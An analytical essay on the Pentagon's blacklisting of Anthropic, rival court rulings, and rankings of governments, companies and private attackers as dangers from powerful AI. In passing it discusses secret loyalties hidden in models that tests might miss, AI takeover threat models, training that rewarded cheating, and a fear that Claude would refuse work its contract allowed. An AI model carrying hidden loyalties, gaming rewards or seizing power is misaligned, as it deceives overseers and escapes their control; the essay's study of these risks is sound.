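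Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a memo in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, called Anthropic a hostile party. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would have been very unlikely to come so close to a deal with it.

Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) notes that no American company had publicly received this label before. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But the military did not stop using Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

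### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under section 3252 of the military code, along with the two social media posts. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) considered the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September.

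The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress had covert attacks in mind, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 act covers similar acts by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The act's list of dangers includes sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, and ends with "otherwise manipulate".

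The appeals court's majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under the 2018 act too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The phrase "any person" supports the majority, but the other acts listed with "manipulate" are mostly hostile, which supports Henderson's reading.

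The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording doesn't explain, because the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions whichever law it uses. Lin found that the government had done this, because Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

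The government's best evidence on this point is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was punished only when it refused a contract term. But a failed negotiation doesn't explain why Hegseth's post was so broad. Stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office would not have made any weapon safer, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of the company, fits the breadth of the post better.

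The judges also interpreted some of the same facts differently. The appeals court gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin, apparently discussing the same incident, noted that the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She saw no emergency that prevented the government from hearing from Anthropic before acting, but the appeals court pointed to the Iran war, which began within days.

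Politics may have played a part. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

Both courts had to consider a danger much like secret loyalty, which Anthropic could in principle build into a future model. Lin was reassured because the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model before using it. She may have been too optimistic, since Lamerton and Roger found that tests of a model's answers could miss a narrow loyalty. But Lin also pointed out that other suppliers' models pose the same risk, and the Pentagon had blacklisted only the supplier that argued with it in public.

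### Where the case stands

The government needed only one of its two designations to remain in effect. Lin's ruling still blocks the designation under section 3252, but the other, under the 2018 act, lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove Claude from their military work. According to Newsmax, that act could also lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies after a review.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

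Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in the court record. Either Anthropic's terms have changed since the talks or he overstated them.

### Would any state tolerate a rival?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, thought the clash was inevitable. According to Wiblin (2026), who disagrees with him, Thompson's argument starts from Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, a company that builds powerful AI is building a power that could rival the US military, and no government will accept that. In Thompson's view, Anthropic therefore had to submit to the government or expect it to try to destroy the company.

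The government punished Anthropic severely, as Thompson's theory predicts, but it has not destroyed the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic also did not behave much like a rival power. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, whereas a company seeking power over the military would want the military to depend on it.

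Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, doubts that fear of a rival power motivated the government. In a March recording, he argued that a government with that fear would have made rules for every leading AI company, protected their designs from Chinese spies and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, it punished one company and offered contracts to its competitors. In June, the administration restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which partly supports Thompson's view. But it was worried that outsiders might use the models for hacking, not that the companies might challenge the state.

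Wiblin also replies that Thompson goes from predicting what powerful governments do to accepting it. Even if the government's attack on Anthropic was predictable, it could still be illegal, and Lin found that much of it was.

### Elected officials and company executives

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes the same argument more carefully. He argues that even a harmless-looking term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier has a say in those judgements, its executives are making military policy that voters can't change.

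Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting is some evidence for Luckey's view. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No commander should have to call a company during an attack. But the Pentagon would have had to call only for exceptions to two limits, and Wiblin adds that the contract didn't let Anthropic suddenly cut the military off.

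Luckey's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Anthropic accepted it could do, but it doesn't justify trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the designation, arguing that uncertainty about a vital supplier is dangerous in itself. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

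Appeals to democracy also have to take Congress into account. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to them discussed none. Lin's ruling therefore enforced limits that elected legislators had set on an appointed official. Public opinion doesn't clearly favour the Pentagon either. In a YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use as said the military should use AI however it wanted.

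OpenAI's deal is a problem for Luckey's position. Altman, like Amodei, is unelected, and Sanders and Schneier report that he promised to uphold the same safety principles when OpenAI took over the work. According to Wiblin, the Pentagon also accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending the contract, though it had called such conditions intolerable from Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon objected only to limits that might restrict it in practice.

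### Oversight, coercion and new laws

The investor Marc Andreessen accused people of calling for government control of AI and then opposing it as soon as it arrived. Wiblin, who has called for government oversight for years, answers that people can reasonably support some kinds of control and reject others. Someone may want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety and still object if he closes them to collect bribes.

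The distinction is sound, but the September ruling makes it harder to apply. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal basis, so it was plainly coercion. The designation under the 2018 act rests on a law that Congress passed and an appeals court upheld, yet it came from the same officials on the same day as the designation that Lin struck down. A statute alone is therefore not enough to separate oversight from coercion. The designation under the 2018 act did badly on two better tests: whether the same rule applies to every company in the same position, and whether a company can answer the accusation before the penalty begins.

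Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier trust neither side. They think that the Pentagon should be free to buy what it needs, that Anthropic should be free to refuse, and that only the government's threats were inappropriate. They call Amodei's stand mostly posturing, because Anthropic had taken a military contract and worked with the surveillance company Palantir, and because a reputation for ethics is valuable when the leading models are so similar. They argue that Congress should restrict mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if the public rejects them, and that it should give companies stronger protection in government contracting.

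They wrote on 3 March, before the cost to Anthropic was clear. A company risking billions of dollars in revenue is probably doing more than posturing, though it could also have expected to gain customers. Their view that the Pentagon could easily replace Claude also looks too simple. OpenAI stepped in quickly, but the military kept using Claude in a war, and by April government agencies were reportedly adopting Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

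Their main conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A limit in a contract lasts only as long as the supplier insists on it and the customer can't find another supplier, whereas a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. But the case also shows that legal protections can be weak in practice. The 2018 act required the Pentagon to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before the designation. The Pentagon didn't, and the D.C. Circuit called the omission harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, the more determined an official is to punish a company, the less the company's right to respond protects it.

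### How far each side restrained the other

Anthropic refused the Pentagon permission for uses it objected to, but could not prevent them. It also drew public attention to those uses, as an official can by resigning in protest. A single company's refusal is a weak check when others are willing to sell. If, hypothetically, each supplier independently had an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, a government with one possible supplier would be refused 80% of the time, but the chance that five suppliers would all refuse is only about 33%. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models before the dispute, which it could keep using even if their makers objected.

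Competition therefore protects a government from depending on one company, but makes it harder for any company to restrain the government. In Cotra's scenario, the leading developer's refusal and its power over the state would both matter much more. This dispute can't show how a government would treat such a company, because Claude had competitors. The government also didn't carry out its threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept refusing.

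The government acted against Anthropic much faster than the courts restrained it. Several agencies began cutting ties with the company on the day of Trump's post, while Judge Lin's first order came 27 days later. The D.C. Circuit let the other designation stand throughout. The courts still mattered, because the government fought the case there and lost its broadest ban.

But the government punished a company for openly refusing a request, which is much easier than catching one that secretly misuses its models. A developer that planned to betray the military would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep the contract.

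## Can the three risks be ranked?

Several writers have ranked the actors or estimated how likely one of them is to cause a disaster. They have little evidence, because the disasters they worry about have never happened.

### Governments first

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he worries about AI being used to destroy, but worries more, probably substantially more, about people using it to seize or hold power. He ranks the actors who might do this in order of severity:

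1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that lead in AI. Their safeguards normally stop the army and intelligence agencies from turning on citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. They can't build leading models, but they could seize the data centres that foreign companies have built there.
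4. AI companies. They have the best models and the most expertise, and could try to manipulate their millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei judges each actor by its access to AI, the political power it starts with and its history of repression. The order depends on how much weight each factor gets. Companies would rank first on access to AI alone, but he ranks them last, mainly because they have no police or army.

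Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. His order also suits Anthropic's business. He uses the danger from China to argue for withholding advanced chips from it, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and to justify supplying American defence agencies, which were then among Anthropic's customers. These interests are a reason to check his arguments rather than dismiss them, since he could have left companies off the list. His weakest argument, made in January 2026, is that a company's preparations for taking power would look suspicious. That summer, OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agents were doing, so such preparations might go unnoticed.

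Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* makes a more sweeping case against governments. It argues that AI scientists who warn about "bad actors" overlook the state, which has the worst record. The article treats the state as different in kind from any company because it claims a monopoly on legitimate force, and argues that companies may win favours from officials but remain under the state's control. It adds that American government agencies funded the early research behind today's models, and that several leading developers now supply the military or intelligence services.

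Governments have the worst record, but companies and private killers have rarely had the means to do as much harm. When the East India Company had an army and the right to collect taxes, it may have caused deaths at a rate similar to Rummel's average for governments. The record is therefore better evidence that unchecked power is dangerous than that governments will always be the ones to abuse it.

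Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, worries about concentrated control of AI, whether by a government or a company. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

### Coups and AI takeover

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doesn't clearly rank governments above companies. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guesses that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Without AI, he puts the chance of a coup at around 2%. He calls companies and the executive branch the key threats because the country barely regulates companies and constrains the executive branch poorly.

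Davidson and his co-authors also consider coups about as important as AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, but much more neglected. If takeover by AI would be far worse than takeover by a person, a careless developer is more worrying than a president who might attempt a coup.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans the other way. He points out that developers train AI models to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. A person who seized a country would probably be more ruthless than average and might be sadistic or vengeful, traits he thinks are less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer stupid mistakes.

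He calls this a rough note and gives two good reasons to doubt it. If an AI seized power, that would show its training had failed in at least one important way. Future models may also spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens the second reason, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

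The trade-off could matter even if takeover by a person were much less bad than takeover by AI. If it were a tenth as bad, a measure that cut the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points but raised the chance of an AI takeover by one point would do more harm than good.

### A tyranny that lasts for a thousand years

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more.

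Caplan argues that policy failures didn't end the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of people starved. Their regimes softened after they died, because some of their successors saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. A regime could keep its elite loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so stagnation wouldn't threaten it.

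His estimate therefore depends heavily on how many countries there are. If the number doesn't fall over the next 1,000 years, he puts the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1%. If it falls to one, he puts the chance at 25%. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government.

His estimate also depends on technology. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he would put the chance at 3% if parents could use it freely and 10% if governments regulated it extensively. He reasons that parents want many different things for their children, whereas a government might select for obedience.

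Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the real danger to such regimes came from senior officials who hid their doubts. But if AI could work out people's opinions from everything they wrote, as Amodei fears, a dictator could remove those officials before one of them succeeded him. Caplan's own argument is therefore a reason to raise his estimate.

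He also thought it highly implausible that one country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself for long enough to conquer the rest. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, which supports his view at today's pace of progress. But if AI research accelerates as much as Cotra thinks it might, a lead of a few months could be enough for conquest.

The estimate is a considered guess, and Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously. Spread evenly, his 5% over 1,000 years is about 0.15% over 30 years, far below Davidson's 10%. But the two estimates are hard to compare, because a coup in one country is much easier to achieve than a world government that lasts for a millennium.

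### Might one ruler be acceptable?

Most of these rankings assume that unchecked power in one person's hands would be a disaster. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* disputes this. The author imagines one person in permanent control of an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and guesses that there is a 90 to 99% chance this would turn out well or very well and a 1 to 10% chance it would turn out very badly.

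The author argues that rulers have mostly done harm because they feared rivals, wanted their subjects' wealth or received bad information. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. A Soviet regional official promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with unlimited wealth, no rivals and an honest adviser would have none of these reasons to cause suffering, and the author expects most people to become kinder in that position. Giving many people such powerful AI seems riskier to the author, because one of them would probably be vicious enough to use it for mass destruction.

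Nobody has ever held power of this kind, so history offers little evidence. The essay's main historical example is Russian serfdom, and the author admits that everything in it about the period came from asking AI models. The person who wins such power also wouldn't be chosen at random. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson says a single ruler is more likely to be a psychopath than the members of a ruling group of ten, who would also bring different moral views and have to compromise.

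The essay's own figures imply a serious risk. A 1% chance of a very bad, irreversible outcome may be acceptable if the alternative is probable extinction, but not if ordinary safeguards would probably work. Even the essay describes a single ruler as, at best, the least bad option.

### What experts say

Surveys of experts mostly compare kinds of harm, so they give only indirect evidence about which actor poses the greatest risk. The closest comparison comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,345 AI researchers rated 11 scenarios for the next 30 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 73% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents weren't asked whether they considered a scenario likely, severe or both.

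In a later round of the survey, from December 2024, respondents estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10%, twice the figure a year earlier. The estimate combines every way AI might cause such a disaster, so it can't be used to rank the actors.

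In late 2025, MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The experts rated each risk anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Without extra safeguards, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and concentrated power an 18% chance, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that both estimates stayed above 10% even with cost-effective safeguards.

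That small lead for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't mean the experts feared private actors most. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* quotes the study as forecasting cyberattacks by both states and non-state groups, and the category of concentrated power covers both companies and governments. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The researchers warn that the categories overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together.

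A smaller poll of 103 AI researchers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, had a similar result. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, while 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated corporate power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions. The difference is only ten people and could easily be due to chance. The surveys suggest that experts worry about attacks and concentrated power to a similar degree, but they don't show which actor is the most dangerous.

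### A model with invented numbers

Amodei's fear of private attacks comes from adding up a very rare motive across millions of people. The same kind of arithmetic can compare private users with a few powerful holders of AI. If each of *n* users independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose that ten million people can use powerful AI and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. That figure could come from Bostrom's suggestion that about one person in a million would cause one if they could. Ten million users would include about ten such people, each with perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding in a given year.

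For a government or a developer, the model multiplies the yearly chance of an attempt to seize power by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A holder with no rivals has a 2% chance of trying each year and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. With five holders, each is just as likely to try but has only a 5% chance of succeeding, because the other four can resist. The last two columns assume that a private catastrophe does harm for five years and a takeover for 50.

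| Who has powerful AI | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Years of harm, if it happens | Expected years of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million users | 9.5% | 5 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 vetted users | 0.01% | 5 | 0.0005 |
| One holder | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Five holders | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 |

In the model, ten million users together are almost ten times as likely to cause harm as one holder. Over ten years, the chances grow to about 63% for the users and 10% for the holder. But when the duration of the harm is included, the two risks are almost equal. If a takeover lasted 1,000 years, as in Caplan's scenario, the expected harm from one holder would be 10 years, about 21 times that from the ten million users.

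Counting years also treats a year under a dictator as equal to a year after a plague, but how the two compare is a moral judgement that can't come from the model. Someone who thinks the plague year is five times as bad would multiply the users' score by five, which puts users well ahead again.

Vetting seems to remove nearly all the private risk, even if vetted users are no safer than anyone else, as in the table, but somebody has to decide who passes. The total is about 0.5 expected years of harm if one holder controls access for 10,000 vetted users, compared with about 0.73 if five holders sell to ten million users. Vetting by one holder is therefore safer unless a takeover would last more than about 95 years, in which case the extra danger from the single holder outweighs the private attacks that vetting prevents.

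The inputs are too uncertain for the model to rank the risks, since even a tenfold error in one input can reverse the order. If each user had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten million users would together have a 1% chance, the same as one holder. The expert estimates cover different events and don't narrow the range much. Spread evenly over five years, the MIT panel's figures come to about 4.6% a year for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.9% for concentrated power. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of a coup in the United States over 30 years comes to only 0.35% a year.

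### What changes the order

Faster AI progress makes developers more dangerous even if their leaders become no more ambitious. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of attempting a takeover. If rivals with similar models limit its chance of success to 5%, the yearly risk of a successful takeover is 0.1%. If automated research puts it so far ahead that it would succeed half the time, the risk rises to 1%. Davidson thinks the danger of coups could come and go within one four-year presidential term, so voters might have no chance to react. He also thinks the danger could nearly disappear afterwards if governments' AI systems are built to protect the balance of power.

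Better defences mostly reduce the danger from private users. If cleaner air, early-warning systems and secure software stopped nine out of ten attacks, the model's yearly chance of a successful attack by private users would fall from 9.5% to 1%. The same defences would do little against a government that already controlled the police. A ranking based on biological attacks may therefore not hold for cyberattacks, which are easier to defend against.

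The ranking also depends on the country. Davidson's 10% estimate applies to the United States, which has leading developers and a powerful president. In China, where the government is already autocratic, citizens have more reason to fear that AI will make its rule permanent. In a country whose government can't control its territory, armed groups may be the most urgent danger.

A country that buys its AI from abroad also has to worry about foreign governments, and for a small country, a foreign government may be more dangerous than its own. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson imagines the United States selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests, or giving a few Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligence. He offers these as possibilities, without evidence that any government plans them.

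The model also assumes that each actor decides independently. Private attackers might copy one another, as some mass shooters do. If the average number of attacks stayed the same and they came in groups of five, the chance of at least one in a year would fall from 9.5% to about 2%, but a country might face five epidemics at once. Among powerful holders, a shared weakness would matter more, because having five holders offers little protection if one attacker can use the same security flaw to take control of all five systems.

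### How fear of one actor helps another

The risks also affect each other directly. Suppose a private catastrophe has a 10% chance of leading to emergency rule that never ends. With ten million users, this adds nearly one percentage point to the yearly chance of tyranny, about as much as the single holder contributes in the model. Attributing that extra risk to the state almost doubles the state's score, while attributing it to the attackers raises their expected years of harm from 0.48 to 0.95. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since the attackers create the emergency and officials choose to prolong it.

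Fear may raise the risk of totalitarianism even without an attack. Caplan argues in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic that this risk rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can prevent a grave danger. He warns people who want countries to unite against global threats that "unification itself is the greater threat". He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation.

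*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, raises the same worry about international monitoring of dangerous technologies that Bostrom raised about his own surveillance scheme. But 80,000 Hours doesn't think lasting totalitarianism is particularly likely.

Measures against one actor can also strengthen another. People who fear the state have a reason to publish powerful models so that no government can control them, but this also gives the models to terrorists. Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI because he fears China most, although he ranks democracies second among the actors he fears. He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it. Suppose arming a democracy halves the yearly chance that a foreign autocracy will dominate it, from 1% to 0.5%, but raises the chance that its own government will do so from 0.2%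 to 0.8%. The total risk to its citizens would rise from about 1.2% to 1.3% a year, even though the policy reduced the threat they feared most.

Some safeguards avoid this problem because they give nobody new power over other people. For example, air-cleaning devices in schools and hospitals would make a biological attack less deadly, and therefore less likely to bring an emergency government to power.

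## Should one project, a few companies or everyone hold powerful AI?

People who fear different actors tend to want different owners for powerful AI. Some who worry about spies, terrorists or reckless companies want one public project to control the best models. Many who worry about governments want those models to be held as widely as possible. Today a few companies compete under light regulation, which is somewhere between the two.

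### The case for a public project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a public project in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him from its research staff. In *IV. The Project*, an essay from *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same as powerful AI. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to pay for chips and electricity.

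His main argument is that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence, because he thinks it would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and no democracy lets a chief executive command its nuclear weapons. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the American government in check for a long time, while the special boards of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese spies, because that would require vetting staff, watching them constantly and guarding the data centres. He expects competing companies to rush, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems.

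The idea of a single project has some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper also claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's argument about command works well against companies but less well in favour of governments. One check he cites is that generals can refuse illegal orders, but an automated army could remove that check. He compares the arrangement he expects to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but those companies compete with each other, while a merged laboratory would have no American competitor. He recognises the danger of secrecy and suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials who run the new project, since even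 the vice president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project.

He also has money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, though a government takeover could hurt such a fund as easily as help it. His forecast has partly come true. The US government began restricting new models in 2026, but the laboratories have not merged.

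### Nationalisation in 2026

In 2026 American politicians and journalists on the left also argued for public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which a public fund would hold. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile reply, the government would get voting rights, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. The companies would stay separate but share an owner, so a president who controlled the fund could press all of them at once to accept a contract that one of them had refused.

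In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling for the government to take over the companies completely. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. He makes a stronger point that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, still works there despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

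Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, since France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies. This would be hard to do legally, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

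Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the "Security State", but nationalisation would give their models to that same state. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have given it orders instead of threatening it with the Defense Production Act.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June. He counts partial stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation and sees four dangers in any form of it:

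- Officials would choose which companies and designs survived, so there would be less innovation.
- Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the agency that regulated airlines, found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped to abolish it.
- The United States would lose the private investment and competition that put it ahead of other countries.
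- Governments would use their stakes to control what AI models tell people.

His best evidence is for the fourth danger. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Officials who do this would probably also press an AI company to change its model's answers.

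Thierer proposes broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead. He doesn't discuss engineered epidemics, or what to do about a company whose model is far ahead of everyone else's. His first point also supports a public project for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe.

The companies have been ambivalent. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, suspects that AI companies want the government involved for selfish reasons: to protect them from lawsuits, including over copyright, and to support their finances as they lose customers to open-weight models. Karp has his own interest in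 the matter, because Palantir depends on government contracts.

Some proposals would give the state a model without giving it a monopoly. The journalist Ezra Klein suggested a "public option", a government model that would compete with private ones. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes this idea. A public option would be much less dangerous than a single project as long as private models remained about as good as the government's.

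### What merging the laboratories would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison, although Forethought presents it as a rough research note. It examines how merging the Western laboratories would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would leave fewer Western competitors to race, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. If the United States pooled its chips, it could gain a longer lead, which would allow it to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to delay the United States by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its laboratories to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause when it was close to winning.

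Security is hard to judge too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five companies independently has a 10% chance a year of having its best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 41%. A single project would be safer if its own chance were lower than that, and it could afford much better protection. But it would also attract the most determined spies, and with enough staff and buildings it might give them as many ways in as the five companies would.

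Competition more clearly limits any one developer's power. Rival companies have the skill to detect secret loyalties in each other's models, and they have good reason to expose them. They also push each other to sell their best systems, because a company that stops selling good models loses its customers. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would probably also work closely with the president, since directing one project takes less time than directing five. Its founders could require it to share access and stay out of politics, but nothing would force it to follow these rules once it was powerful.

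Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends partly on its view that AI systems with the wrong goals have less than a 10% chance of causing disaster. Someone who put that chance at 50%, and thought a merger would give people more time to prevent disaster, could reasonably favour the merger. The events of 2026 don't settle the matter, because OpenAI's break-ins are a reason to want fewer reckless competitors, but the blacklisting of Anthropic makes it harder to trust the government with a monopoly.

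Forethought also rejects the argument that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If a leading model cost $100 billion to train and the market for such models were worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market equally would each make a profit of $25 billion. If the market were worth only $150 billion, both would lose money, and one would probably leave. High costs therefore reduce the number of developers, but whether only one survives depends on how much customers will pay.

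### Why rivalry cuts both ways

Under the second arrangement, a few regulated companies hold the best models. Customers can switch suppliers or use one company's model to check another's. But competition leaves less time for safety work, because a company that stops to fix a problem may lose its lead.

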